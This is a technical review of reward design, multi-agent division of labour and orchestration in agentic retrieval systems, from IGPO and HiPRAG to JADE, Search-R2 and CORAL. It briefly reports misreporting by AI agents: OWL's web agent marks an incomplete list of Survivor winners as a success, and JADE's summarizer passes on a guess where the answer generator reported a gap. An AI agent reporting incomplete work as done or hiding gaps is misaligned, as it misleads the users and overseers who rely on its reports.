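$$p_t = \big(P_t(a_1) \times P_t(a_2) \times \cdots \times P_t(a_L)\big)^{1/L}, \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

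Here $P_t(a_j)$ is the probability of token $a_j$ after turn $t$, given the question, the run so far and the answer's earlier tokens. Taking the $L$th root keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. The final turn still receives a reward for the answer itself. The model's probabilities change even in runs that end in a wrong answer, so a group of failed attempts can still provide a training signal.

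On seven question sets, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.7 (again measured by word overlap) with both kinds of reward and 51.9 with the final reward alone. A three-billion-parameter model scored 47.6 with both and 32.3 with the final reward alone. With the turn rewards alone, the larger model scored 52.8 and the smaller one 34.4, so most of the gain came from combining the two kinds of reward.

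IGPO doesn't credit each search only for its own gain. It adds up the rewards from a turn to the end of the run, since an early search can make a later one possible. The museum run shows the effect, with invented probabilities and leaving out the final reward:

| Search result | Probability of "1931" afterwards | Gain from this search | Gain from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.05 | | |
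| Museum's page | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Swimmer's page | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Biography | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Adding up the gains rightly credits the museum search for supplying the name, but it also gives the useless swimmer search as much credit as the biography search. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by first subtracting the group's average reward from each turn's reward, so a search with no gain normally counts somewhat against the agent.

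*CIGPO* (2026) instead rewards each turn only for its own gain, measured as a change in the logarithm of the probability, and passes no reward back from later turns. The swimmer search would earn nothing, but the museum search would earn much less than the biography search it made possible. CIGPO also measures the gain with a frozen copy of the model. IGPO uses the model being trained, so the same search can earn a different reward later in training.

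Two other methods also use information gain. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) keeps IGPO's turn rewards but changes how much each turn can affect the model. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain earlier in the process, to choose which partly finished searches to continue during training.

All of these methods require a known correct answer, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limit for open-ended tasks. A market report, for example, has no single reference answer. *InfoPO* (2026), a method for agents that ask users questions, instead measures how much a piece of feedback changes the agent's next action by comparing cases with and without the feedback. This part of the reward doesn't require a reference answer, but misleading feedback can change an action as much as useful feedback.

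### Rewarding economical searches

HiPRAG and TeaRAG evaluate individual steps but combine the results into one score for the whole run. A correct answer reached through good searches can therefore score higher than one reached through wasteful searches, but each search doesn't get its own reward as it does in IGPO.

In HiPRAG, a program checks every step while the agent trains. For a step with a search, it gives the agent's query to the model as a standalone question, without any results. If the model reaches the same conclusion unaided, the search counts as unnecessary. For a step without a search, another model checks the reasoning and the conclusion, and an error counts as a missed search. The reward for a run is

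$$R = (1-\lambda_f)\,A + \lambda_f\,F + \lambda_p\,s\,A\,F$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, $F$ is the same for the format, and $s$ is the share of steps that pass their check. In the main experiments, $\lambda_f$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_p$ is 0.4, so a right answer in the right format earns between 1 and 1.4. A wrong answer earns no bonus for good searches, so the agent can't collect the bonus just by passing the step checks. This also means the bonus can't help when every attempt fails.

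When Wu and colleagues compared systems with the same seven-billion-parameter model and training method, the bonus cut the rate of unnecessary searches from 5.2% to 2.3% and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%. Missed searches also fell, from 43.3% to 32.6% of the steps without a search. Their abstract reports a larger fall in unnecessary searches, from over 27% to 2.3%, but the higher figure comes from systems in earlier work.

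In a test with a three-billion-parameter model, discouraging only unnecessary searches lowered accuracy slightly, from 59.3% without any bonus to 58.8%, and raised missed searches from 47.5% to 52.7%. Discouraging only missed searches raised accuracy to 63.3%, and discouraging both raised it to 64.1%. For these small models, failing to search did more harm than searching too often. The check also counts a search as wasted whenever the model already knew the answer, which would be the wrong rule for an agent that has to cite its sources.

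TeaRAG rewards finding the necessary evidence in few steps. For each piece of evidence a question requires, a program finds the closest match among the agent's queries, among the retrieved texts, and among the agent's summaries. It adds up the match scores in each of these three sets and divides each sum by the number of steps $k$. The museum question requires two pieces of evidence, the architect's name and the year of birth. An agent that matches both perfectly scores 2/2 = 1 if it takes two steps and 2/4 = 0.5 if it takes four.

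Zhang and colleagues use these scores to select pairs of better and worse runs on the same question, then train the model to prefer the better run. For multi-hop questions, the better run needs an overall process score of at least 0.7. The four-step museum run would reach only 0.55 even with full marks on a small additional term, so it could not be used as the better run, however accurate its answer.

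TeaRAG used 61% fewer output tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model and 59% fewer with a 14-billion-parameter one. Its exact-match accuracy was slightly higher than the best competing system's, at 45.1% versus 43.4% with the smaller model and 47.4% versus 46.5% with the larger. The smaller TeaRAG model and its competitor started from different language models, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Part of the token reduction comes from shorter retrieved text rather than fewer steps, because the count includes retrieved text and TeaRAG replaces some passages with short facts from a graph.

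### The shortage of training examples

TeaRAG's reward also requires the necessary evidence to be marked for each question, and few question datasets include this. *Data-Centric Perspectives on Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that data for search agents is generally scarce. Developers need tasks hard enough to require planning and several dependent decisions, as well as trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's reasoning, queries, results and choices. The survey covers data collection, task construction, evaluation and training.

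*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) presents reinforcement learning as a way to train without high-quality demonstrations, which it describes as difficult to produce at scale. Search-R1 needs only questions and answers, because the model produces its own trajectories. But under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question it always or never answers correctly, so the questions have to match its ability. The range of sources is also narrow. Search-R1 and HiPRAG both train on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and search the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

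Zhang and colleagues built synthetic trajectories for the first round of training from MuSiQue, a dataset that includes the sub-questions and evidence for each multi-hop question. They had a larger model turn these into natural queries and used templates for the summaries, producing 7,357 training examples. They then had the trained model attempt each of 10,000 questions eight times, scored the attempts and selected pairs of them for further training, repeating the process as the model improved. The eight-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6% accuracy after training on the synthetic examples alone, and 45.1% after also training on its own attempts.

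One likely reason for the difference is that the manufactured searches never fail, because Zhang and colleagues built each set of results around the passages that contained the evidence. An agent trained only on such examples would never see a query return the wrong Ana Keller, so it would have no example of rejecting a page and rewriting the query.

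## How is retrieval divided among several agents?

The agent that searched for Ana Keller did everything in one context. A designer can instead split planning, searching and reading among separate agents, so that the agent writing the second query never reads about the architect of the 2009 wing. Each agent then depends on what the others pass to it.

### How surveys sort the designs

A survey by Singh and colleagues, first published in January 2025 and since revised, classifies agentic RAG systems by the number of agents, the control structure, the agents' autonomy, and how the system represents knowledge. The first two are worth separating because three agents in a fixed chain work differently from three agents under a coordinator. The number of agents can be ambiguous, though, because several systems run a single model under different prompts. JADE, described below, could be counted as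 one model or as eight agents.

Mishra and colleagues, writing in March 2026, divide agentic retrieval systems into three classes. In a single-agent system, one agent plans, searches and answers. In a planner-executor system, a planner breaks up the task and an executor carries out the searches. In a multi-agent system, several agents share the decisions and interact. The classes describe where the planning happens, not how often a system searches, and a system with several agents may still search only once. The classes overlap. JADE has a planner and executors, but they also work as a team of interacting agents. Search-R2 fits none of the classes neatly, and Mishra and colleagues give it its own label, "actor-refiner architecture", in a table of example systems.

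Tang and colleagues sort the designs by how the agents specialize. MA-RAG has an agent for each step of the work, JADE has a planner that coordinates specialists, and Search-R2 has one role that searches and another that repairs. This classification gives the clearest picture of what each agent does but shows less about how the agents learn their roles. Tang and colleagues cover that learning in another part of their survey, so they discuss MMOA-RAG there, although its roles closely resemble some of JADE's.

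None of the three classifications covers the content that agents pass to one another. Mishra and colleagues come closest by listing what each module outputs, such as a graph of sub-tasks or a tool call, but they don't specify whether a finding comes with its source or any sign of doubt. For the museum question, the first agent could pass on only the name "Ana Keller", add that another architect designed a wing in 2009, or forward the whole page. The system would be classified the same way in each case, but an agent that received only the name could not tell that the question has two possible answers.

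### Division by step, by source and by checking

When retrieval is divided by task step, each agent completes one stage and passes its result to the next. The three agents in the first museum example worked this way, and an early mistake affected every later stage.

When retrieval is divided by source, each agent searches a different collection. One might search a museum's archive while another searches old newspapers. They can work at the same time, but some agent then has to merge their findings and settle any contradictions.

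Agents can also be divided so that one does the work and another checks it. The checker needs to see the evidence as well as the answer. If the question is about an architect, for example, a birth year taken from a swimmer's page looks as plausible as one taken from the architect's biography.

A system can combine these divisions. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes scientific surveys, with separate agents for retrieving papers, ranking them, extracting information, outlining, writing, reviewing and refining. Most of these agents divide the work by step, and the reviewer adds a checking role. A single agent searches all the sources, including Semantic Scholar and arXiv, so the system does not divide the work by source. MA-RAG, MMOA-RAG, JADE and Search-R2 don't either; each searches only Wikipedia in its main experiments.

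### MA-RAG: an agent for each step

Nguyen, Chin and Tai (2025), in *MA-RAG*, assign four roles through prompts, with no additional training. Most of these "agents" are a single model call with its own context, not a loop of their own. For the museum question, they would work roughly as follows:

| Agent | Receives | Returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's question | A list of steps | Identify the architect, then find that person's year of birth |
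| Step definer | The plan, the current step and earlier results | A detailed query | "In what year was the architect Ana Keller born?" |
| Extractor | The query and the retrieved passages | Notes on the relevant facts | "Ana Keller, the architect, was born in 1931" |
| Answerer | The query and the notes | An answer to the step | 1931 |

After the step definer runs and before the extractor does, an ordinary embedding search finds the passages. The planner runs once, and the other three agents run for every step. The planner decides how many steps there are and what they cover, but it writes the whole plan before the first search. It is also prompted not to include steps that verify earlier ones, so no agent has the job of checking the others' work.

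The answerer works from the extractor's notes, not the original passages. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the question was when the publisher of the magazine *Woman's Century* was founded. According to a retrieved passage, a local council was established in 1894 as a chapter of the publisher, the National Council of Women of Canada. The extractor wrongly recorded 1894 as the national council's founding date. The answerer still chose the right year, 1893, because more notes supported it. Although the faulty note quoted the original sentence, the answerer did not notice the misreading and treated the two dates as a conflict between documents.

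On two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, MA-RAG with Llama3-70B matched the reference answer 50.7% and 43.1% of the time. A single ReAct agent with a 70-billion-parameter model scored 39.2% and 32.6%. MA-RAG's lead was even larger on Natural Questions (58.1% versus 43.9%), although most of those questions need only one search. Some of the lead may come from exact-match scoring, which favours short answers. MA-RAG's answerer has instructions to give only the necessary names or brief facts, while the ReAct agent answers in full sentences in the printed examples.

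Nguyen and colleagues also removed the extractor and the planner in turn:

| Version, with Llama3-70B | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 58.1% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| No extractor | 53.4% | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| No planner | 57.9% | 36.2% | 26.4% |

Without the extractor, the answerer receives the passages directly, so the lower scores are good evidence that filtering the passages helps. The planner result is harder to interpret because the system searches only once without the planner, so the test measures the value of searching in several steps, not the value of a separate planning agent. The ReAct agent, which could search repeatedly without a separate planner, scored higher on both multi-hop sets than MA-RAG without its planner.

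In another test, Nguyen and colleagues ran one agent at a time on the smaller Llama3-8B. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy fell by 8.6 points with a smaller answerer, 4.0 with a smaller planner, 3.3 with a smaller extractor and 0.6 with a smaller step definer. On HotpotQA, no replacement reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and the smaller planner reduced it slightly more than the smaller answerer did. The HotpotQA result conflicts with their conclusion that the answerer is consistently the most sensitive to model size.

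### MMOA-RAG: one reward for three agents

If developers train each agent separately, its goal may not match the system's. For example, an agent trained to pick passages that people mark as relevant won't necessarily pick those that help another agent answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this by training three agents together. In their system, MMOA-RAG, all three share one Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, with a different prompt for each role.

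A query rewriter turns the user's question into one or more sub-questions. A standard search program, which the researchers don't train, retrieves passages for them. A selector receives ten passages and returns the identifiers of those worth keeping, and a generator writes the answer from the selected passages. The order of these steps never changes, and the rewriter writes every sub-question before the first search, so it couldn't put Ana Keller's name in a query. Under Tang and colleagues' test, this control flow is not agentic. Chen and colleagues call the rewriter, selector and generator agents because reinforcement learning trains each to act for a reward.

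The model first learns each role from examples. In the joint stage that follows, agent *i* receives the reward

$$R_i = F_1 + P_i$$

where $F_1$ is the word overlap between the final answer and the reference, and $P_i$ is a penalty for that agent alone. The rewriter loses 0.5 for writing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeated or badly formatted identifiers, and the generator loses 0.5 for an overlong answer. If the final answer scores 0.8 but the rewriter wrote five sub-questions, the rewriter receives 0.3 and the other two receive 0.8.

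The shared score rewards each agent for work that the others can use, but it can also penalize an agent for another's mistake. If the selector discards Keller's biography and the answer is wrong, the rewriter gets a low reward for a good query. A second model, the critic, reduces this problem by predicting the reward from each agent's input. Training then uses the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. The critic still can't identify which agent caused a particular failure.

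The joint stage raised F1 from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA, from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and from 46.7 to 48.6 on AmbigQA, where most questions need only one search. Further training might have helped even without the shared reward, so Chen and colleagues also tried leaving each agent out of the joint stage in turn. Including all the agents worked best, and leaving out the selector reduced performance the least.

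The selector adds little even after training. Without it, the other two agents, trained together, scored within 0.4 points of the full system on both multi-hop sets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator learns to ignore irrelevant passages during joint training. If so, training can make a separate filtering agent largely redundant, although a similar agent was useful in MA-RAG, whose agents are not trained.

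### JADE: a planner and the agents that carry out its plans

*JADE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also led by Chen, extends joint training to systems that choose their own sequence of steps. It addresses a problem in planner-executor designs that train only the planner and leave the executors unchanged. The planner can then produce a sensible plan that the executors can't carry out, which *JADE* calls a strategic-operational mismatch. For the museum question, a planner might rightly put "When was this architect born?" second, but the search fails if the executor that writes the query doesn't replace "this architect" with Keller's name.

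JADE keeps a shared list of questions and answers, which begins with the user's question. The program passes the first unanswered question to a planner, which either splits it or has it answered. To split it, the planner chooses between an agent that writes sub-questions to answer in order and one that writes independent sub-questions. The new sub-questions are then added to the list. To have a question answered, the planner chooses which of a query rewriter, a retriever, a document selector and an answer generator to run, and in what order. When every question on the list has an answer, or the system reaches its step limit, a summarizer writes the final response. All the roles except the retriever use the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model.

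The shared reward is the final answer's F1 score minus penalties for rounds and searches. An agent whose output breaks the required format also receives an individual penalty. The round and search penalties need careful tuning. When Chen and colleagues set both weights to 0.1, the system stopped doing multi-step work after about 100 training steps and answered every question with a single search. With suitable weights, the planner learned to use one round for most Natural Questions queries and to split HotpotQA questions into ordered sub-questions.

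JADE averaged 53.9 over seven question sets. With the same base model, MMOA-RAG averaged 45.6, Search-R1 43.9, and MAO-ARAG, a similar design that trains only the planner, 41.2. Adding the document selector raised average F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA from 57.1 to 58.2 in the jointly trained system, but lowered it from 41.7 to 41.1 in a system with untrained executors.

These results show that training the executors helps a great deal, but not that the mismatch was the main problem. Chen and colleagues also kept JADE's trained planner and gave it different executors:

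| Executors | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained for the task | 36.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o, not trained for the task | 55.5 | 58.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained jointly with the planner | 59.5 | 57.0 | 58.2 |

The JADE paper concludes that more capable executors cannot by themselves resolve the mismatch between planner and executors. Yet using GPT-4o as the executor, without training it alongside the planner, gained 15.7 points, compared with 17.1 for joint training, and did better than joint training on HotpotQA. Most of the 17.1-point gap could therefore come from the weakness of the small untrained executors, or from answers worded differently from the reference. A better test of the mismatch would train the executors for their own tasks but with a different planner. Mishra and colleagues go further than this evidence when they present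 JADE as a solution to the mismatch.

JADE's list also limits the summarizer to the answer to each sub-question, without the passages behind it. The answer generator is instructed to write "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer, but the summarizer is instructed to avoid that reply unless absolutely necessary and to give the answer it thinks most correct. The final response could therefore contain a guess where the answer generator had reported a gap, without telling the user.

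### Search-R2: an actor and a refiner

*Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between an actor and a refiner that checks it. The actor reasons and searches as in Search-R1 until it has an answer. The refiner then reads the whole attempt, including the retrieved passages, and judges whether it is coherent. If not, the refiner identifies the first step that went wrong. The program keeps everything before that step, and the actor redoes the rest. If the actor had reported the swimmer's year of birth, the refiner should keep the museum search, which correctly found Keller's name, and have the actor redo the work from the query "Ana Keller born" onward. The actor and refiner are the same model with different prompts, and they are trained together.

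Cutting an attempt can also ruin a right answer, so a refiner is not certain to help. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for attempt $y$, $\alpha(y)$ the probability that the refiner accepts it, and $J_{cut}(y)$ the average reward if the refiner cuts it and the actor continues from there. With bars for averages over all attempts, He and colleagues show that one round of refining changes the average reward by

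$$\Delta J = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\alpha(y),\, R(y)-J_{cut}(y)\big) + (1-\bar{\alpha})\,(\bar{J}_{cut}-\bar{R})$$

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the refiner tends to accept attempts that cutting would make worse. The other term is the share of attempts the refiner cuts, multiplied by the average effect of a cut.

Suppose that half the attempts are correct, with a reward of 1, and half are incorrect, with a reward of 0. After a cut, an incorrect attempt has a 0.3 chance of becoming correct, and a correct one has a 0.6 chance of staying correct. A refiner that cuts only the incorrect attempts raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.65, while one that cuts half of all attempts at random lowers it to 0.475. He and colleagues also require the refiner to be good at choosing where to cut, but this isn't strictly necessary under the formula. An incorrect attempt's reward can't fall below 0, so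 even a badly placed cut can help if the refiner picks incorrect attempts.

During Search-R2's training, an attempt gets a reward of 0 if its answer is wrong, and otherwise 1 plus the share of retrieved passages that a separate judge rates as useful. Across seven question sets, Search-R2 raised average exact match over Search-R1 from 35.0% to 40.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.0% to 44.6% with Qwen3-8B and from 45.6% to 50.8% with Qwen2.5-32B. Of the 5.4-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B, the refiner alone accounted for 3.9 points, the reward for useful passages for 0.7 and training the refiner's own decisions for 0.8.

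Search-R2 still outperformed Search-R1 when the researchers let Search-R1 make twice as many attempts per question during training, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. However, a stronger baseline was available. Jin and colleagues' best seven-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 scored 43.1% on the same question sets, compared with 40.4% for Search-R2.

Allowing more corrections brought diminishing returns. In a simpler version with the largest model, raising the limit from one to four increased accuracy from 49.3% to 50.9%, and most attempts needed no more than one correction.

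He et al. describe the method as correcting reasoning in real time, but they also report that it adds no delay in use because the refiner is not deployed. Users therefore run a single agent. The gains are evidence for using a checker during training, but they don't show that having a second agent check each answer would help.

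## Who decides which agent receives what, and when?

Nguyen and colleagues decided in advance that MA-RAG's extractor would read the passages and its answerer would read only the notes. In JADE, a trained planner makes some of these choices while the system works on a question. Scheduling information means choosing which agent receives which content, and when. Scheduling model calls on hardware is a separate problem. In *Astraea*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut average completion times by up to 25.5% by changing which agents' requests a processor handles first, without changing what the agents read.

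A designer can decide which agent receives what, and when, before any question arrives, a program can decide once the question arrives, or a model can decide again after every step.

### Rules written in advance

In a fixed workflow, the designer writes the routing rules. LangGraph, a software library for building agents, implements such a workflow as a state machine. Each step updates a shared record, called the state, and the next step depends on what the state contains. For the museum question, the workflow could move on to the biography search once the state contains an architect's name, and return to the museum search if it doesn't. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this explicit control makes complex behaviour easier to reason about, test and debug. LangGraph can also save the state partway through, so a run can pause for a person's approval and then resume.

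*Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as decision trees. Engineers list the states a task can be in and write, for each one, where the task goes next and what text the next agent receives. The paper's main example is OWL, a general-purpose assistant. OWL's planner splits a task into subtasks, which go to worker agents for web search, documents, and reasoning and coding. If a subtask fails, the planner splits the whole task again. OWL's models choose the subtasks, but its designers fixed the possible outcomes of a subtask, success or failure, and what happens after each.

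Ren and colleagues object that writing the rules takes a lot of work and that nobody can list every state an open-ended task might reach. The museum rule above has the second problem. It checks for an architect's name, but the museum's page contains two.

### Connections chosen before the run

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, had a program learn which agents should send their output to which others. Trying every arrangement is impractical. Seven single-step agents have 42 possible one-way links, each present or absent, which makes more than four trillion combinations before excluding those with loops. GPTSwarm instead gives each possible link $i$ a probability $\theta_i$ and looks for the probabilities that maximize

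$$\mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}\big[\,u(G)\,\big]$$

where $G$ is a set of links drawn at random according to the probabilities, $D_\theta$ is the resulting distribution, and $u(G)$ is how well the agents perform with those links. In each round of training, the program draws several sets of links, leaving out any link that would complete a loop. It runs the agents on sample problems and makes the links in high-scoring sets more likely.

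In one experiment on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, half of the agents were told to give wrong answers. Training brought the group back to about the level of a single honest agent but no higher, which Zhuge and colleagues attribute to the honest agents all having the same prompt. Seven agents with different roles outperformed a single agent by 2.1% (plus or minus 1.1). *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) compares GPTSwarm with other methods and reports that GPTSwarm's training improved efficiency, by removing links, more than it improved accuracy. Improving the agents' prompts contributed more to accuracy.

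GPTSwarm learns one set of links for a whole task or dataset, so every question in the set goes through the same connections. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MasRouter*, choose a new arrangement for each question. A trained controller reads the question and picks a pattern of collaboration, such as a chain, a tree or a debate. It then sets the number of agents to

$$k = \lceil \delta \cdot \gamma \rceil$$

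where $\delta$ is its estimate of the question's complexity, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the maximum number of agents. With a maximum of six and a complexity of 0.4, the product is 2.4, which rounds up to three agents. The controller next picks their roles one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, and finally a language model for each role. Like Mishra and colleagues' objective, its training objective subtracts a weighted cost from the quality of the answer.

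On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, MasRouter lowered the cost from $0.363 to $0.185 compared with an earlier method. Its five test sets cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not retrieval, where the work needed may be hard to predict from the question alone. MasRouter might sensibly assign three agents to the museum question, but it does so before any search has shown that the museum's page names two architects, and it can't add a fourth agent afterwards.

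Learning an arrangement also requires extra runs of the system. GPTSwarm's experiment with dishonest agents used 200 rounds of four arrangements each, or 800 runs. Training adds 1% to the number of runs if the system then answers 80,000 questions, but doubles it if the system answers only 800. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers report the resources used for this optimization and how many queries reuse the result.

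The benefit may also be smaller than the original experiments suggest. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested GPTSwarm and four methods that remove agents or links, using the same prompts, models and starting arrangements for all five. Across five starting arrangements and four sets of problems, the learned arrangements scored an average of 0.77 points below the starting ones. Removing the same amount of structure at random lowered scores by 0.44 points. Without one extremely poor GPTSwarm run, the learned arrangements would show an average gain of about 0.1 points, so the average effect on accuracy is very small either way.

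One reason is that some of these problems hardly needed six agents, so almost any arrangement looks efficient on them. The pruning method AGP reduced the text read by agents arranged in a star from about 11,900 tokens per question to about 90, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 94.6% to 93.0%. On HotpotQA, where the agents had tools, none of the five methods improved accuracy significantly. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a method can reduce token use by cutting off the agents that search or run code, which would defeat the purpose of a retrieval system. They used only small models, with four to eight billion parameters, so the methods may behave differently with stronger ones.

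### Choosing the next agent at each step

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, leave the decision until the run is under way. In their system, Puppeteer, a central orchestrator reads the task $\tau$ and the state $S_t$, which includes what the agents have produced so far. It picks the next agent $a_t$ with probability

$$\pi(a_t \mid S_t, \tau)$$

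The agent's output becomes part of the state, and the orchestrator picks the next agent. The run ends when the orchestrator picks a special agent used only for stopping, or when the system reaches its limit. Reinforcement learning trains the orchestrator with a reward for good answers and a penalty for computation that grows with each step.

Training Puppeteer's orchestrator with a pool of large models raised the average score on four tests from 0.689 to 0.773. Token use fell in almost all settings. With a pool of smaller models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two of the four tests. Puppeteer trains only the orchestrator, so its gains are limited by what the existing agents can do, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out. JADE's joint training is meant to remove this limit.

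Puppeteer chooses which agent acts next but doesn't write instructions for it. According to Ren and colleagues, it adds the previous agents' outputs to the next agent's context. In the museum example, the agent that looks for the biography would receive everything the first agent reported, including the architect of the 2009 wing, but no instruction about which architect to look up.

Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026), in *PROGROUTER*, divide the decision in two. A coordinator agent chooses the next role, such as analyst or coder, and a separate program chooses which language model will fill it. The program first gives the work so far a progress score $g$, where 1 means complete. It then predicts how much progress $\hat{y}(m)$ each available model $m$ would add, and picks the model with the highest value of

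$$V\,(1-g)\,\hat{y}(m) - \mathrm{cost}(m)$$

This is a simplified form of their rule. The constant $V$ weights progress against cost, and the cost term covers time and energy, with a penalty that grows as the run uses up its budget. The factor $1-g$ gives a predicted gain less weight as the task nears completion. With $V$ equal to 1, a predicted gain of 0.1 counts as 0.08 when $g$ is 0.2 and 0.01 when $g$ is 0.9. The program therefore tends to use higher-cost models when much of the work remains.

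One of the tests used 100 questions from ASQA, which require long answers that cite retrieved evidence. ProgRouter's citation precision, a measure of whether the cited evidence supports the answer, was 92.1%, compared with 89.8% for MasRouter. Using the best single model at every step gave a slightly higher precision, 92.3%, but ProgRouter used 16% less energy.

With ProgRouter, designers no longer have to specify which model handles each state, but they still have to write rules in advance that define progress for each kind of task. The rules sort a run into one of four conditions, from invalid to complete, and the progress score also counts the requirements met so far. If the rules treat a partly finished search as finished, the score rises and the program may choose a weaker model for the next step.

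### An orchestrator that writes the instructions

In Ren and colleagues' system, an orchestrator chooses the recipient and wording of each message. The other four agents are a planner, a web agent, a document agent, and a reasoning and coding agent. All five communicate through two operations from a toolkit called CORAL. "Send" delivers a message in ordinary language to a named agent, and "wait" pauses an agent until it receives a message.

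Every message must go to or from the orchestrator. If $o$ stands for the orchestrator, agent $a_i$ may write to agent $a_j$ only if

$$i = o \quad \text{or} \quad j = o$$

This rule permits 8 of the 20 one-way links among five agents, forming a star with the orchestrator at the center. The web agent can't send a page directly to the document agent, so the orchestrator has to pass on whatever the document agent needs.

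At step $t$, the orchestrator writes its message $m_{o,t}$ from three inputs:

$$m_{o,t} \leftarrow f_o(\mathcal{H}, q, p_o)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the history of messages, $q$ is the user's question, and $p_o$ is the prompt that describes the orchestrator's job. The message to the agent is either a request for information or an instruction. The agent uses its tools if necessary and replies, and both messages become part of the history.

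The formula for a worker's reply also includes $\mathcal{H}$, but it is unclear whether a worker receives the whole history or only its own exchange with the orchestrator. If every worker receives the whole history, the orchestrator controls which worker acts next but has much less control over what information each one gets.

Only the orchestrator can submit the final answer. Its prompt includes an instruction to confirm the answer with the planner or another suitable agent first. After 30 minutes, it has to submit the best answer it has. These fixed rules leave open the order of the work, including what to do when a worker fails.

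Ren and colleagues found in the system's logs that the orchestrator responded to failure in several ways. Sometimes it rewrote the instruction for the same agent, and sometimes it gave the job to a different one. In one case, the web agent could not find out when someone had added a label to an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The orchestrator then asked the coding agent to get the date through GitHub's programming interface. When a subtask fails in OWL, the system plans the whole task again, which can repeat work that had already succeeded.

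### The missing birth dates

A harder problem arises when a worker fails but reports success. One task required the name and birth date of every winner of the American television show *Survivor* up to August 2023. OWL's web agent found every name but not every birth date. Neither of OWL's two labels fitted a result that was mostly right but unusable, and the agent marked the subtask as successful. Later subtasks used the incomplete list, and OWL gave a wrong final answer.

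In the CORAL system, the orchestrator read the list itself, noticed that some dates were unknown, and told the workers that every entry needed a date before the task could continue. In another case, a worker asked to list albums released before 1999 included two from 1999. CORAL's orchestrator removed them, while OWL passed them on.

These cases show why some agent should compare a result with the original request, but not that the whole route has to remain open. OWL's designers could add a third label for partial results, or have a strong model read every result before the workflow continues. That reading step would be a fixed rule that didn't require anyone to foresee missing birth dates in particular. Ren and colleagues also selected the logs these examples come from, and they don't report how often the orchestrator missed a similar problem or rejected a good result.

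### The comparison with OWL

Ren and colleagues compared the two systems on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The tasks require searching the web, reading documents and running code, and each has one answer that a program can check. In the first setting, all the agents used Grok 4.1 Fast. In the second, the workers used the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini, while the orchestrator and planner, and OWL's planner and coordinator, kept Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows how many tasks each system solved at each level, where Level 3 is the hardest.

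| System and setting | Level 1 (53 tasks) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) | All (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, strong model throughout | 40 | 53 | 13 | 106 (64.24%) |
| OWL, strong model throughout | 43 | 50 | 13 | 106 (64.24%) |
| Orchestrator, weaker workers | 42 | 52 | 11 | 105 (63.64%) |
| OWL, weaker workers | 39 | 44 | 8 | 91 (55.15%) |

When every agent used the strong model, the two systems solved the same number of tasks and the orchestrator used slightly more tokens, so free-form routing brought no overall advantage. With weaker workers, OWL solved 15 fewer tasks and the orchestrator only one fewer. The most likely explanation is that the orchestrator helped mainly by catching and repairing workers' mistakes. If so, its advantage should shrink as workers improve, at least on tasks of this difficulty.

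The weaker-worker setting also changed which model judged the work. In the *Survivor* case, OWL relied on the worker's own report of success, and in this setting the worker is the weaker model. In CORAL, the stronger model reads the results. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of run-time routing from the benefit of having a strong model check a weak one. Testing a version of OWL in which Grok 4.1 Fast judged every subtask would help separate them.

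The size of the gap is uncertain too. Each system ran once in each setting, and the paper gives no margin of error. If the two scores came from independent samples of tasks, the difference of 8.5 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 10.6 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could give a narrower margin, but the paper reports only totals. The orchestrator solved two more Level 1 tasks with weaker workers than with strong ones, which suggests chance can shift a score by a few tasks.

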